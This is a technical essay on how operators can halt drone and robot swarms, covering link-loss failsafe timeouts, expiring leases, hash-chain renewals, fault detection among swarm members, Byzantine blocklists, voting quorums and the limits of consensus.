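| Lost link | Silence before reacting | Default response | Distance flown at 8 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| PX4, remote control | 0.5 s | Return home | 4 m |
| PX4, offboard computer | 1 s | Switch to a mode flown by a pilot | 8 m |
| ArduPilot, ground station | 5 s | Depends on settings | 40 m |
| PX4, ground station | 10 s | None | 80 m |

Manufacturers choose how long a drone waits after losing its data link and what it does next. Skydio lists returning home as the response for its X10D drone. DeltaQuad's *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger* page lists the same response after 60 seconds, during which a drone flying at 8 m/s would travel 480 m. The Civil Aviation Authority would not accept returning home as a way to terminate a swarm's flight.

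Fear of false stops has shaped these settings for years. Mackay (2014), in *Copter GCS failsafe*, worried that a ground-station failsafe would make ArduPilot drones return or land unexpectedly. In *Failsafe Changes*, a thread on ArduPilot's forum, a user whose radio kept triggering the failsafe was advised to disable it for the time being. In another reply, someone pointed out that 5 seconds is already a long timeout for a heartbeat that should arrive every second, and that repeatedly lengthening it would defeat the purpose.

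A false stop can also destroy the aircraft. In the forum post *Telemetry Loss While Flying in Autonomous Mode*, the owner of a 7.5 kg fixed-wing aircraft says it lost its link and switched to a holding pattern. The throttle dropped to zero, and the aircraft stalled and crashed. The owner planned to raise the minimum throttle, which seems sensible, but also to turn off the response to link loss. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that people may turn off a safeguard that triggers too often.

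### The longest unsupervised run

A robot can travel some distance after the operator issues the last renewal. Let L be the length of the lease, e the error of the robot's clock over that time, c the interval at which the robot checks whether its lease has run out, and r its reaction time. With speed v and braking deceleration a, the robot travels at most

D = v × (L + e + c + r) + v²/2a

Suppose a quadcopter from the running example has a 5-second lease, which it checks every 0.25 s, and its clock runs 2% slow, which adds 0.1 s. With a reaction time of 1 s, it could travel 8 × 6.35 + 5.3 = 56 m before stopping, just inside the 60 m buffer. The longest lease that fits is about 5.5 seconds. PX4's 10-second default would be too long even with the response switched on, and the shortest time PX4 allows is 5 seconds.

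The lease has to count from the moment the operator issues it. If it counts from the moment it arrives, a renewal that takes 6 seconds to cross the swarm through slow relays adds another 48 m. Gray and Cheriton make the same correction for their workstations. In simplified form, the time the holder can actually use is

usable time = max(0, lease length − message delay − clock allowance)

Under this rule, a robot can't use a 5-second lease that arrives 6 seconds after it was issued. Slow relays cause false stops at the far side of the swarm, so the operator has to either speed up the relays or lengthen the lease.

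A lease works as long as the clocks run at nearly the same speed, even if they show different times. In *Bodega* (2025), a system for keeping copies of data consistent, the holder stops using a lease slightly before it ends, and the grantor waits until slightly after the end before treating it as expired. A swarm operator can do the same. With the figures above, every quadcopter whose timer and brakes work has stopped moving within 7.7 seconds of the last renewal. The operator knows this without receiving any confirmations, which avoids the crowded return channel that delayed the status lights in the Army's tests. But a drone with a broken timer or a jammed motor controller may not stop in time.

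### False stops and burst losses

A shorter lease also makes false stops more likely. Suppose the ground station sends a heartbeat every T seconds, each robot misses any one heartbeat with probability p, and a robot stops after m misses in a row. If losses are independent, a swarm of N robots has about

F = N × (3600/T) × (1 − p) × pᵐ

false stops an hour. The factor 1 − p counts each run of misses only once, from the last heartbeat that arrived.

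If heartbeats are sent every 0.5 s, 10% are lost, and a quadcopter stops after 6 misses in a row, it flies 24 m before reacting, and the swarm has about 0.65 false stops an hour. If the drones wait for 10 misses, that distance rises to 40 m, and the rate falls to about 0.00007 an hour, or one in about 15,000 hours of flying. Reaction and braking bring the 40 m to 53 m, which still fits inside the buffer. Waiting for four more misses makes false stops ten thousand times rarer and adds 16 m of travel, so the longer wait seems to have almost no downside.

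Real losses come in bursts, which makes this calculation unreliable. The heartbeat dropouts in the Army's field test are an example. The ground station registers a dropout only after 15 missed replies in a row. At its transmission rate, independent losses at a 10% rate would produce such a run about once in five million years.

A simple model of bursts gives very different numbers. Suppose each drone flies into a radio shadow λ times an hour, and the shadows last τ seconds on average, with long ones exponentially rarer than short ones. The swarm then has about

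F = Nλe^(−W/τ)

shadows an hour that last longer than the waiting time W. If each drone meets six shadows an hour and they last 2 seconds on average, it spends only 12 seconds an hour, or 0.3% of the time, out of contact. The table compares the false stops from these shadows with those from independent losses:

| Misses before stopping | Distance before reacting | Total stopping distance | False stops an hour, independent losses | False stops an hour, radio shadows |
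|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 m | 29 m | 65 | 221 |
| 6 | 24 m | 37 m | 0.65 | 134 |
| 8 | 32 m | 45 m | 0.0065 | 81 |
| 10 | 40 m | 53 m | 0.00007 | 49 |

Raising the limit from 6 missed heartbeats to 10 now makes false stops less than three times rarer. To get down to one false stop an hour, the drones would have to wait almost 13 seconds and would fly 102 m before reacting. Sending heartbeats more often doesn't help, since a shadow blocks all of them. The shadow figures are invented, so a designer would need to measure how long the gaps last at the actual site. Their length can't be worked out from the average loss rate alone.

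The model also treats each drone's shadows as separate events. If the ground station's power fails for longer than the waiting time, all 100 drones stop at once.

A better way to reduce the harm is to respond in stages. A quadcopter could hover after 3 seconds of silence, carry on if a renewal arrives, and land only if the silence lasts 20 seconds. In the example with shadows, the swarm would still have 134 brief hovers an hour, but only about one needless landing every 37 hours. The distance the buffer must cover stays at 37 m because the drone brakes at the first stage.

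PX4 already does something similar for most failures, hovering for 5 seconds by default before it takes further action. ArduPilot's *Plane Failsafe Function* page describes a "short failsafe" as the first stage for a fixed-wing aircraft that loses its remote control signal. A fixed-wing aircraft can't hover, so it has to circle, which takes more room.

### Who may renew the lease

If robots can renew one another's leases, the timer may never run out. Two compromised drones that fly off together could keep renewing each other until their batteries are empty. A group of healthy drones could do the same if a hill cut them off from the operator. In the design by Zhu and colleagues, a cut-off group appoints its own "brain" robot. That robot would be the obvious choice to issue permission, and the group would continue its mission while the operator tried to stop it.

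Each renewal therefore needs fresh proof that it came from an authority outside the swarm. Robots can still relay renewals to neighbours that the ground station can't reach, as long as they can't create them. A digital signature achieves this. So does a chain of codes, which extends the single stop code for broadcast commands:

1. Before take-off, the operator picks a long random number and hashes it 2,400 times in succession, keeping every result.
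2. The operator loads only the final result into the robots.
3. During the flight, the ground station releases the earlier numbers in reverse order, one every half second.
4. Each robot hashes the number it receives and renews its lease if the result matches the last number it accepted. If it has missed some numbers, it hashes several times.

As with the stop code, taking a robot apart doesn't reveal the next number. The chain runs out after 20 minutes, and then nobody can renew the lease, including an attacker who has taken over the ground station.

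An attacker can't replay an old number, because the drone has already moved past it. A more careful attacker could jam one drone while recording the numbers meant for it. After the operator stopped transmitting, the attacker could feed the drone these numbers one by one, and each would look new. To prevent this, the drone has to link every number to a particular half second of the flight and reject it if it arrives too late.

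Permission that expires requires each robot to have a decent clock. A quartz crystal with an error of 50 parts per million drifts by 0.06 seconds in 20 minutes. A clock that runs 2% slow falls behind by 24 seconds in the same time, enough for a quadcopter to fly another 192 m.

Gandhi and colleagues avoid the need for synchronized clocks. A chip on each robot includes its current timer reading in every renewal request, and the reply must contain the same reading. The chip can then calculate the permission's age using only its own timer. In a swarm with one ground station, every robot would need its own request and reply, and the requests would compete for the radio channel.

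In one system, robots renew one another's permission to run, but only after auditing each other's behaviour. Each robot needs renewals from more robots than the attacker can control, so at least one must come from an uncompromised robot. This catches robots that depart from their program. But a cut-off group that follows its program would keep passing its audits long after the operator wanted it to stop, so its permission would also have to depend on renewal from outside the group.

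If only one ground station can renew the swarm's permission to run, that station becomes a single point of failure in a swarm that otherwise has none. A second station that can also issue renewals would keep the swarm flying if the first broke down. However, both would then have to stop sending renewals to halt the swarm, and an attacker who took over either one could keep it flying.

### A timer the main controller cannot reset

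A lease that the main controller enforces gives no protection against an attacker who has reprogrammed that controller. Moving the timer into a protected part of the same processor helps, but the operating system may still decide when the protected code runs. *T-Lease* (2021) describes a lease for servers that should stay valid even with an attacker present. Among other things, it assumes that message delays are limited and that the operating system gives the protected code enough processor time. An attacker who controls a drone's operating system would want to break the second assumption.

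Gandhi and colleagues put the timer on a separate chip instead. No wire runs from the main controller to the chip's reset pin, so an attacker can't restart the chip to gain more time. The chip passes no commands to the motors until it has received a secret key for the mission. Each new key carries a higher sequence number than the last, which stops an attacker from loading an old one. If an attacker withholds the key, the robot stays disabled.

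The power switch should also stay closed only while the chip holds a valid lease, and open if the chip loses power. This is the reverse of the Army's kill switch, and it means a faulty chip can bring down a working drone, which the Army wanted to avoid. If each chip fails once in 10,000 hours on average, a swarm of 100 loses a drone this way about once in every 100 hours of flying.

Cutting the power makes a quadcopter fall, so a designer may want the main controller to land it first. The chip could allow, say, 30 seconds for this, enough to descend 60 m at 2 m/s, and cut the power only if the motors were still running afterwards. A healthy drone would land gently in that time, but a compromised one could fly another 240 m, or further if it can exceed its normal speed. The grace period therefore counts towards the longest unsupervised run, just as the lease does.

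### Missions that continue without a link

There are good reasons for some robots to keep going when they lose contact. A search drone that enters a collapsed building may lose its link within seconds, and stopping there would end the search and possibly strand the drone. Radio barely penetrates water, so a free-swimming underwater robot spends most of its time out of contact. In war, a short lease lets an enemy halt the whole swarm by jamming it for a few seconds. Marshall and Everson, whose kill switch was used in drone tests for weapons research, expect guidance to rely on swarming on a contested battlefield. PX4 and ArduPilot let owners exempt automatic missions from the ground-station failsafe.

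When its permission to run expires, a robot can go somewhere it is likely to regain contact instead of stopping where it is. ArduPilot's SmartRTL mode makes a drone retrace its path, which would lead a search drone back out of a building. For underwater vehicles, ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* page gives the same 5-second default timeout as for drones, which makes sense for a vehicle on a cable. QGroundControl, a ground-station program, lists surfacing among the possible responses, and a robot at the surface can use its radio again. These responses work only if the robot can still navigate and its controller hasn't been compromised.

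The military objection is harder to answer, because a longer lease makes jamming less effective but also lets a captured or faulty drone fly further. If the operator learns that the target was wrong, they can't recall a drone that carries on through jamming, so whoever sends it out has to accept that risk before launch.

Even so, these cases seem to support longer leases more than no leases. A quadcopter without a lease still comes down when its battery is empty, so in effect it has a 20-minute lease that nobody can end early.

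The right lease length depends on how far the robot can travel before it reaches something it could harm. The same formula that gives 5.5 seconds for a robot with a 60 m buffer gives about four minutes for a search drone over open water with 2 km of empty space around it. For satellite links and other slow connections, PX4 waits 120 seconds by default before it treats the link as lost. A robot moving at 8 m/s would travel 960 m in that time.

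## Detecting members that have failed or stopped obeying

A permission that expires doesn't stop a drone with a broken timer or a jammed motor controller. A person or another drone has to notice the fault before anyone can deal with it.

### What silence means

The obvious warning sign is a missing heartbeat. Suppose drone A has heard nothing from drone B for three seconds. B may have crashed, or its messages may be slow or blocked, and A cannot tell which from the silence. If A declares B dead, it will be wrong whenever B's messages are only slow or blocked. If A waits until it is certain and B has crashed, it will wait forever, because when message delays have no limit, the next heartbeat could still be on its way.

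Chandra and Toueg developed a theory of failure detectors for this problem in 1996. A failure detector keeps a list of members it suspects have crashed. It is complete if it eventually suspects every crashed member, and accurate if it doesn't suspect working ones. No detector can guarantee both when delays are unlimited. But Chandra and Toueg proved that members can still reach agreement with an imperfect detector, provided that a majority of them keep working, the working members eventually suspect every crashed one, and there is at least one working member that they all eventually stop suspecting.

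A simple way to build such a detector is to lengthen the timeout whenever a suspected robot turns out to be alive. If message delays have any upper limit, the timeout eventually exceeds it and the detector stops wrongly suspecting live robots. However, there is no guarantee of when this will happen, and a longer timeout lets a runaway drone fly further before the detector suspects it.

The theory also assumes that a crashed member takes no further action. But a silent drone may be lying in a field or flying away with a dead radio, and a missing heartbeat doesn't show which.

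### Synchronized flashing

Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo (2009), in *From Fireflies to Fault Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, used flashing lights instead of a radio heartbeat. Each robot flashes its LEDs at regular intervals and adjusts its timing when it sees its neighbours flash, so the robots synchronise, as some fireflies do. A robot that has failed completely stops flashing, and its neighbours notice. *Fault Detection in Autonomous Robots*, which describes the same method, explains that robots always treat missing flashes as a fault. Because a working robot's flashes can also go unseen, for instance when another robot blocks the view, this rule produces some false alarms.

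The method needs no radio, and it should still work when many robots have failed, because it relies on each robot's own flashes rather than comparison with a majority. *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) describes it as one of the few fault-detection methods for swarms that have been demonstrated on real robots. But those tests covered only complete failures. A robot that was compromised or had jammed motors would keep flashing in time with the others.

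### Robots that have only partly failed

Swarms handle the complete failure of a member better than any other fault. Winfield and Nembrini (2005), in *Safety in Numbers*, analysed a swarm of wheeled laboratory robots that stay together by radio and surround a beacon. They worked out how each of six kinds of fault, if present in a few robots, would affect each of five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had minor effects and six had serious effects.

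All six serious cases involved robots that could not travel but otherwise still worked. Such a robot stays in the radio network, so its neighbours try to stay near it, which holds back the group. A robot that loses all power drops out of the network, and the others steer round it.

For an operator trying to halt the swarm, this ranking is partly reversed, because a moving robot that can't receive a stop command is a much bigger problem than one that can't move. Winfield and Nembrini rate a failed radio as a minor fault because the robot wanders off and the rest carry on without it. They rate a controller that can only drive forward the same way, though they add that robots loose in the environment may be undesirable in some circumstances.

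They also proposed a simple reliability model. Let p₁ be the probability that a robot's motors fail while the rest of it works, and p₆ the probability that it fails completely. If one anchor is enough to stop the swarm from doing its job, a swarm of N robots works with probability

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

With p₁ = 0.1% and p₆ = 10%, reliability peaks at 99.6% with three robots. With 100 robots it falls to 90%, because more robots could become anchors. Winfield and Nembrini attach a "health warning" to this result, and the model does underestimate reliability, since in some of their simulations the swarm pulled free of the anchor.

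Bjerknes and Winfield (2013), in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, measured the effect with ten e-pucks, small two-wheeled robots that moved as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect the beacon but not its direction. Robots that saw the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than robots in shadow did, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon as long as at least five robots were working.

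The researchers then made robots fail and timed how long the others took to leave them behind, with ten runs for each case:

| Failed robots | Average time to leave them behind |
|---|---|
| One, if it didn't slow the swarm at all (baseline) | 328 s |
| One, completely | 387 s |
| Two, completely | 453 s |
| One, motors only | 879 s |
| Two, motors only | 1,279 s |

With two motor failures, the swarm reached the beacon in only six of the ten runs, and in those six, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

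Bjerknes and Winfield used these times to estimate how reliability changes with the size of the swarm:

1. The swarm's width grows with √N and its speed falls with √N. To leave a failed robot behind, it has to move half its width on average, so the time needed is proportional to N. Ten robots took 879 s, which gives t = 87.9 × N seconds.
2. A robot is still working after time t with probability q = e^(−t/M), where M is the mean time before failure. They set M to eight hours, a figure from a two-year record of 13 robots.
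3. The swarm can recover if at least k = 0.9N robots are working.

The probability that at least k of the N robots are still working is

R = Σ C(N, i) qⁱ (1 − q)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to N

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots out of N.

For 40 robots, t is 3,516 s, or about 59 minutes, and q = e^(−3,516/28,800) = 0.885. On average, 4.6 robots fail in that time, but the swarm can tolerate only four failures. The sum gives R = 0.51, so the swarm is about as likely to get stuck as to recover. For ten robots, R is 0.97. A swarm of 100 would need 2.4 hours to leave a failed robot behind, and about 26 more robots would fail during that time, so R is practically zero. With more reliable robots, for which M is 24 hours, the largest swarm with 90% reliability grows from about 20 robots to 70.

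These numbers are probably too pessimistic. The 90% requirement comes from experiments with only ten robots, and the model assumes that every failure is the worst kind, in which a robot's motors stop but it keeps signalling. The underlying argument, that a bigger swarm has more failures per hour and takes longer to recover from each, is stronger. But it applies only to swarms that move as a group and whose members attract each other. In the flights by Balázs and colleagues, each drone headed for its own destination, so a stationary drone would have been in the others' way but would not have held them back.

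Millard (2016) concludes in *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* that, for swarms that move as a group, adding robots doesn't solve the problem of failed robots, and the swarm has to deal with them actively.

A stop command can also cause anchoring, because a stopped robot that is still relaying the command looks to its neighbours just like a robot with dead motors. Each robot should therefore announce that it has stopped, so that the others can pass messages through it without staying near it.

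### Comparing a robot with its neighbours

A robot with dead motors can keep sending heartbeats, so its neighbours have to watch what it does. In Millard and colleagues' approach, robots simulate their neighbours' behaviour and compare the prediction with what they see. The robots therefore need to know in advance what correct behaviour looks like. Tarapore and colleagues avoid that requirement by treating common behaviour as normal and rare behaviour as suspicious.

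Each robot answers six yes-or-no questions about every neighbour it can observe. Two are about whether the neighbour has had other robots close to it or slightly further away for most of the past ten seconds. One is about whether it has moved a reasonable distance, and three are about how often it turns overall, when other robots are nearby, and when none are. The robots share their answers and take the majority view.

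Each robot then classifies the answers with the cross-regulation model, which comes from immunology. For each pattern of answers, the robot simulates one population of immune cells that attack and another that hold the attackers back. The attackers tend to outnumber the other cells when the pattern is rare among the neighbours. If they do, the robot classifies the pattern as abnormal. It considers a neighbour faulty if that neighbour's pattern has been abnormal for most of the past nine seconds. The robots then spend one second pooling their verdicts, and adopt a verdict only if it gets more than five votes.

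Tarapore and colleagues tested this on 20 simulated e-pucks, one of them faulty, with seven types of fault. When all the robots had the same task, such as flocking, the swarm detected motor faults and most obstacle-sensor faults 89% of the time on average. The rate fell to 55% when the obstacle sensors registered nothing, because healthy robots often moved out of the faulty robot's way and made its behavior look normal. It was 32% when the sensors that locate other robots gave wrong readings. In a more complex foraging task, the swarm detected six of the seven faults 84% of the time on average, but it almost never detected the faulty location sensors, which the robots hardly used.

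Healthy robots were wrongly flagged 1 to 3% of the time. In a swarm of 100 quadcopters, that means one to three healthy drones are flagged at any given moment. If a flag automatically cut a drone's power, the swarm would soon lose its healthy drones.

Detection took 51 seconds on average, and 127 seconds when the robots' clocks were not synchronized. An e-puck moving at 5 cm/s covers less than 3 m in 51 seconds, but a quadcopter at 8 m/s covers 408 m, almost seven times the width of the buffer. A shorter observation period would speed up detection, but Tarapore and colleagues found that shorter periods also produced more false alarms.

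The experiments tested only one faulty robot at a time, so they don't show how many the method can handle. Its design suggests a limit of about half the swarm. *Abnormality Detection in Multiagent Systems Inspired by the Adaptive Immune System* (Tarapore, Christensen and colleagues, 2013) describes an earlier version as following a majority rule with some margin of error. If a software bug made most of the drones fly in circles, the method would treat circling as normal and the healthy drones as faulty.

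The first robots to obey a stop command could be mistaken for faulty ones, because they would differ from the majority and look as if their motors had failed. In the 2013 simulations, when one robot began to move away while the rest kept gathering, its neighbours usually classified it as abnormal. Robots that have received a stop command should therefore switch to a fixed rule and treat any neighbour still moving after a few seconds as suspect. Checking whether a neighbour is moving is also much easier than checking six features of its behaviour.

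The method offers less protection against compromised robots. Three of the six answers depend on the turning rate that the observed robot itself reports, and a compromised robot can report a false one. It can also behave like the others until it attacks.

### Telling the faulty robot from its victims

A faulty robot can make its neighbours perform badly too, for instance by blocking their way. Neighbours that judge only by performance may then flag the victims. Cui (2026), in *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection*, tries to separate the two with a numerical "stress" signal. Each robot calculates internal stress from its own loss of performance and broadcasts a signal based on it. It also absorbs stress from the signals of up to six nearest neighbours. The share of stress that comes from inside is

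r = internal stress / (internal stress + external stress)

A value of r near 1 suggests that the robot itself is faulty, and a value near 0 suggests that it is a victim. The robot quarantines itself when its total stress exceeds a threshold that depends on r. The threshold is 0.30 if r is above 0.6, 0.45 if r is 0.4 or less, and 0.35 in between. The robot rejoins the swarm once its stress has stayed below 0.25 for three time steps, so a victim can recover, while a robot with a lasting fault stays in quarantine.

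In simulations of 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty, detection took 1.8 seconds on average. A quadcopter would fly 14 m in that time, and a total of about 28 m before it stopped. About 90% of the quarantined robots were faulty. When neighbours voted on each other's performance instead, only 28% were, hardly better than picking robots at random. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because Cui tuned that method's settings in the same kind of simulation.

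The method still worked when messages were lost, but less well. With 30% of the 120 robots faulty, it wrongly quarantined about 4 of the 84 healthy robots when every message arrived and about 18 when none did. The highest share of faulty robots tested was 50%, in a single run with 60 robots. The method isolated all 30 faulty robots and two healthy ones, so the tests did not reach the share at which it fails.

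Cui's detection time is far shorter than the cross-regulation model's 51 seconds, but the tasks differ too much for a fair comparison. Cui's simulated robots measure their own performance exactly, whereas the e-pucks have to infer a neighbour's condition from noisy observations. In most of Cui's tests, a faulty robot also begins to perform badly before it harms its neighbours. When both happened at once, the share of quarantined robots that were faulty fell from 95% to 57%. Most importantly, Cui's method relies on each robot to quarantine itself, so a compromised robot can avoid quarantine.

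### Accusations and blocklists

A swarm with compromised members needs a way to act on suspicions even though some of them may be lies. Wardega, von Hippel and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Resilience at Swarm Scale*, propose a decentralized blocklist protocol:

1. A robot that catches another in an impossible claim broadcasts a signed accusation. In a swarm that tracks a moving target, for example, it accuses a robot that reports the target in a place where the accuser can see that there is none.
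2. The robots pass on every accusation by flooding.
3. Each robot selects as many accusations as it can without using any robot twice, whether as accuser or accused. Mathematicians call this a maximum matching.
4. It blocks both robots in each selected accusation and ignores their observations from then on.

When one robot accuses another, the others block both because they can't tell which is lying. If honest robots never accuse each other by mistake, every accusation involves at least one compromised robot. Ten compromised robots can therefore get at most ten honest ones blocked, however many false accusations they send.

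The protocol blocks every compromised robot if every possible group of compromised robots is linked by accusations to at least as many honest robots (Hall's marriage condition). This condition can't be met once more than half of the swarm is compromised. The accusations must also get through even if compromised robots refuse to forward them.

Wardega and colleagues give an example with seven robots, two of them compromised. Three honest robots make a total of four accusations. In the matching, each compromised robot is paired with a different accuser. The swarm blocks these four robots and continues to trust the other three.

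In a larger simulation, 100 of the 300 robots were compromised and broadcast false sightings of a target. Within about 400 time steps, every honest robot had blocked all 100, and the swarm then tracked the target almost without error. The protocol also worked in simulations where robots synchronized their clocks or determined their positions, with roughly 30% of the robots compromised.

The assumption that honest robots never make false accusations is a serious weakness. It is reasonable when a robot is accused of making a physically impossible claim, as long as the accuser's sensors work. But accusations based on unusual behaviour would include false alarms like those of the cross-regulation model, and a single false alarm could get two honest robots blocked. Wardega and colleagues leave this problem for future work.

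A gentler option is to reduce a suspect robot's influence gradually. In *Swarm Oracle* (Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), robots stake tokens on their reports about the environment and lose voting power if they contradict the majority or stay inactive. A robot that is stuck or out of contact also loses influence, but can earn it back. The tests used 12 real robots, up to four of them attackers.

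Ignoring a robot ends its influence over the others but leaves its motors running. The blocked honest robots in the seven-robot example keep moving towards the target with the rest of the swarm. A blocked attacker also keeps moving, so it can still crash into other robots or leave the area. Ignoring it completely could make a collision more likely. The drones in the flights by Balázs and colleagues avoid each other using the positions they broadcast, so a drone that ignores a neighbour's broadcasts needs its own sensors to stay clear of it.

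To stop a blocked robot, the swarm could vote to expel it, or other robots could check its logs and trigger a hardware cut-off. If each drone has its own lease, enforced by a separate chip, the operator can also stop renewing the leases of every drone on the blocklist. If ten quadcopters are compromised, this could also ground up to ten healthy ones.

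## Stopping by vote or consensus

A swarm that has lost contact with its operator may have to decide for itself whether to halt, or whether to expel a robot that several members have flagged. The members could vote, since one robot's report isn't enough when that robot may be faulty or compromised.

Stopping by consensus can involve three separate problems: agreeing whether to stop, stopping at the same moment, and bringing a shared speed down to zero. Stopping at the same moment matters if two robots are carrying a beam between them. A flock might try to bring its shared speed to zero by having each robot repeatedly average its speed with its neighbours' speeds. Each problem has its own mathematical limits, but an emergency stop can avoid most of them.

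### How many votes to require

Suppose a swarm has N robots, of which f are compromised and c are unreachable, and every robot stops once q robots have voted to stop. The compromised robots can all vote for a stop that nobody needs, so q has to be greater than f. They can also refuse to vote when a stop is needed, which leaves only N − f − c votes. The quorum q therefore has to satisfy

f < q ≤ N − f − c

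In a swarm of N = 100 robots, with f = 20 compromised and c = 15 unreachable, the quorum q must be between 21 and 65. A workable quorum exists only if 2f + c < N, so with 15 robots unreachable, this swarm can tolerate at most 42 compromised ones.

With the lowest quorum in the range, 21, the compromised robots can raise a false alarm if just one honest robot votes by mistake. With the highest, 65, one more broken radio could block the stop. A quorum of 43 tolerates 22 mistaken votes or 22 more missing ones. The robots also have to sign their votes and carry a list of the swarm's public keys, or a compromised robot could invent extra voters.

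The range is much narrower if the swarm can also vote to carry on. Compromised robots can then vote both ways, telling some members "stop" and others "continue". Any two groups of q robots have at least 2q − N members in common. If that number is greater than f, at least one honest robot belongs to both groups, and an honest robot doesn't vote both ways. This requires

q > (N + f)/2

which is 60 in the example, so only quorums from 61 to 65 work. If every robot is reachable, the two conditions together require N > 3f. This is where the common rule comes from that fewer than a third of the members may be compromised.

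Pacheco and colleagues, for similar reasons, require two thirds of the voting tokens before their robots decide anything. A higher threshold would let attackers holding less than a third of the tokens block a decision by staying silent, while a lower one could let them hold a majority of the tokens counted and force a false result. Attackers made up a third of the robots in 400 long simulated runs and gained control in five. In the other runs, the first agreement took six minutes on average, long enough for a quadcopter at 8 m/s to fly 2.9 km.

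### What a partition does to the vote

Now suppose all 100 radios work, but a hill splits the swarm into groups of 60 and 40, with 12 compromised robots in the larger group and 8 in the smaller. Whether the honest robots in each group have enough votes to stop it depends on the quorum:

| Quorum | Group of 60 (48 honest) | Group of 40 (32 honest) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 to 32 | Yes | Yes |
| 33 to 48 | Yes | No |
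| 49 to 65 | No | No |

The quorum of 43 that seemed adequate for the whole swarm leaves the smaller group unable to stop itself. If the rule instead required a majority of whichever robots are in contact, all 20 compromised robots could fly off with 10 honest ones and control every vote in that group.

*Partition-Tolerant and Byzantine-Tolerant Decision-Making for Distributed Robotic Systems* (Keramat, Peña Queralta and Westerlund, 2022) describes separate committees that can work in different partitions and exchange results later. A committee can record a decision only when at least two thirds of its members are in the same partition. Exchanging results later suits the paper's task of making a shared map, because groups can merge their maps when they meet, but a stop decision that arrives only then may be too late.

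The swarm could instead vote on permission to continue, so that each robot's lease expires unless a quorum renews it. A group too small to renew its leases then stops. With a quorum of 61, both groups in the example would stop, including their healthy robots.

### Stopping at the same moment

Computer scientists have used the Two Generals problem since the 1970s to show the limits of communicating over an unreliable link. In the problem, two armies on opposite hills will win only if they attack together. Their generals communicate by messenger, and the enemy in the valley may capture any messenger.

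Suppose some exchange of messages guaranteed a joint attack, and take the shortest one. The sender of the last message never learns whether it arrived, so must attack either way. The other general must then attack even if the message doesn't arrive. The last message was therefore unnecessary, and the exchange wasn't the shortest. Repeating the argument removes every message, which leaves two generals who attack without having communicated.

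No protocol can guarantee that two robots on an unreliable link will either both act on a new order or both ignore it, but repeating the order can make agreement very likely. If a link loses 10% of messages independently, sending the order ten times leaves one chance in ten billion that a robot misses it. The order can also include a delay, such as "Stop in two seconds", so that all the robots that receive it stop together, to within the error of their clocks. A quadcopter moving at 8 m/s would fly another 16 m before then.

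Leases can't guarantee that two robots carrying a beam will stop at exactly the same time, because the last renewal may reach one robot and not the other. The robots therefore also need a mechanical safeguard, such as a joint that gives way.

Most swarms don't need to stop simultaneously. If one quadcopter follows another at 8 m/s with a gap of 27.5 m, the one behind can start braking up to 3.4 seconds later without hitting the one in front. A relayed command usually reaches neighbouring drones within about one relay interval of each other, and that interval was only about 0.6 seconds even in the slower outdoor flights.

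### Agreement without a deadline

Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in 1985 that, unless the answer is fixed in advance, no method without random choices can guarantee that the working members will all reach the same decision if one member may crash and messages can take any length of time to arrive. This holds even if every message to a working member eventually arrives.

The members of the swarm can't tell whether a silent robot has failed or is only slow, so they could wait for it forever. If they are allowed to decide without it, its late messages may still affect what they decide. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved that there is always some order of message arrivals that keeps the decision open indefinitely.

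The theorem rules out a guarantee that voting will finish, but robots can still use a method that never produces two different answers and nearly always produces one. Random choices can reduce the chance of an endless vote to zero, and a known limit on message delays removes the obstacle. The Two Generals problem, by contrast, assumes that messages can get lost but no participant crashes.

A quadcopter with 20 minutes of battery can't wait indefinitely for a vote to finish, so it needs a deadline. Each robot could, for example, stop if it hasn't received a decision within five seconds. Some robots might then receive a decision to continue just before the deadline while others miss it and stop. That is acceptable if a robot can stop safely while its neighbours fly on.

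### When one valid signal is enough

If a stop is irreversible, the robots arguably don't need to agree on anything, as long as one valid stop signal spreads to all of them. Each robot keeps working until it receives the signal, then stops without waiting for the others. Extra copies of the signal have no effect, whatever order they arrive in. Because no robot has to choose between conflicting commands, the 1985 theorem on the impossibility of consensus doesn't rule this out.

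The argument holds for a signed command from a trusted operator, and it extends to votes if robots forward proof that the quorum was reached. Suppose the quorum is 43, 30 honest robots vote to stop, and 13 compromised robots send their votes to only half of the swarm. That half counts 43 votes and stops, while the other half counts 30 and keeps flying. To prevent this, any robot that has collected 43 signed votes should pass them all on. At 64 bytes per signature, the bundle takes 2,752 bytes, compared with 16 bytes for an operator's stop code. Some signature schemes let the voters produce one short joint signature instead.

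The argument fails if someone can reverse the stop. If one robot receives "stop" and then "resume", and another receives them in the opposite order, the first keeps flying and the second stays stopped. A single operator can solve this by numbering the commands, but several people or robots with equal authority would first have to agree on the numbering. Expelling a member also requires agreement, because it changes who may vote, and robots with different membership lists could disagree on whether a later vote has passed.

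Spreading the signal also isn't enough if a partial stop is dangerous, as with the beam.

### Why one stuck robot defeats averaging

In ordinary averaging, each robot i updates its speed x to a weighted average of the speeds it hears and its own:

xᵢ(t + 1) = Σ wᵢⱼ xⱼ(t)

where the weights w add up to 1. Suppose 100 quadcopters all hear each other and weight all speeds equally. Ninety-nine have stopped, but one has a jammed throttle and keeps flying at speed v, which it reports honestly. If x is the speed of the other 99, it becomes (99x + v)/100 in the next round. The difference between x and v therefore shrinks by 1% per round, and after t rounds

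x(t) = v(1 − 0.99ᵗ)

With v = 8 m/s and two rounds a second, the drones that had stopped are moving at 4 m/s after 35 seconds and at 7.2 m/s in under two minutes. This can happen without an attack on the swarm. It also happens in a sparser network, though more slowly, as long as the stuck drone's speed influences every other drone, directly or through neighbours.

*Blockchain Technology Secures Robot Swarms* (Strobel, Castelló Ferrer and Dorigo, 2020) describes the same weakness for any shared value. If one robot never changes its value, all the others eventually converge on that value.

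### Discarding extreme values

A method called W-MSR (weighted-mean-subsequence-reduced) protects averaging against up to F bad neighbours. Usevitch and Panagou (2018), in *Resilient Leader-Follower Consensus to Arbitrary Reference Values*, summarize the steps that each robot takes in every round:

1. It sorts the values it has received.
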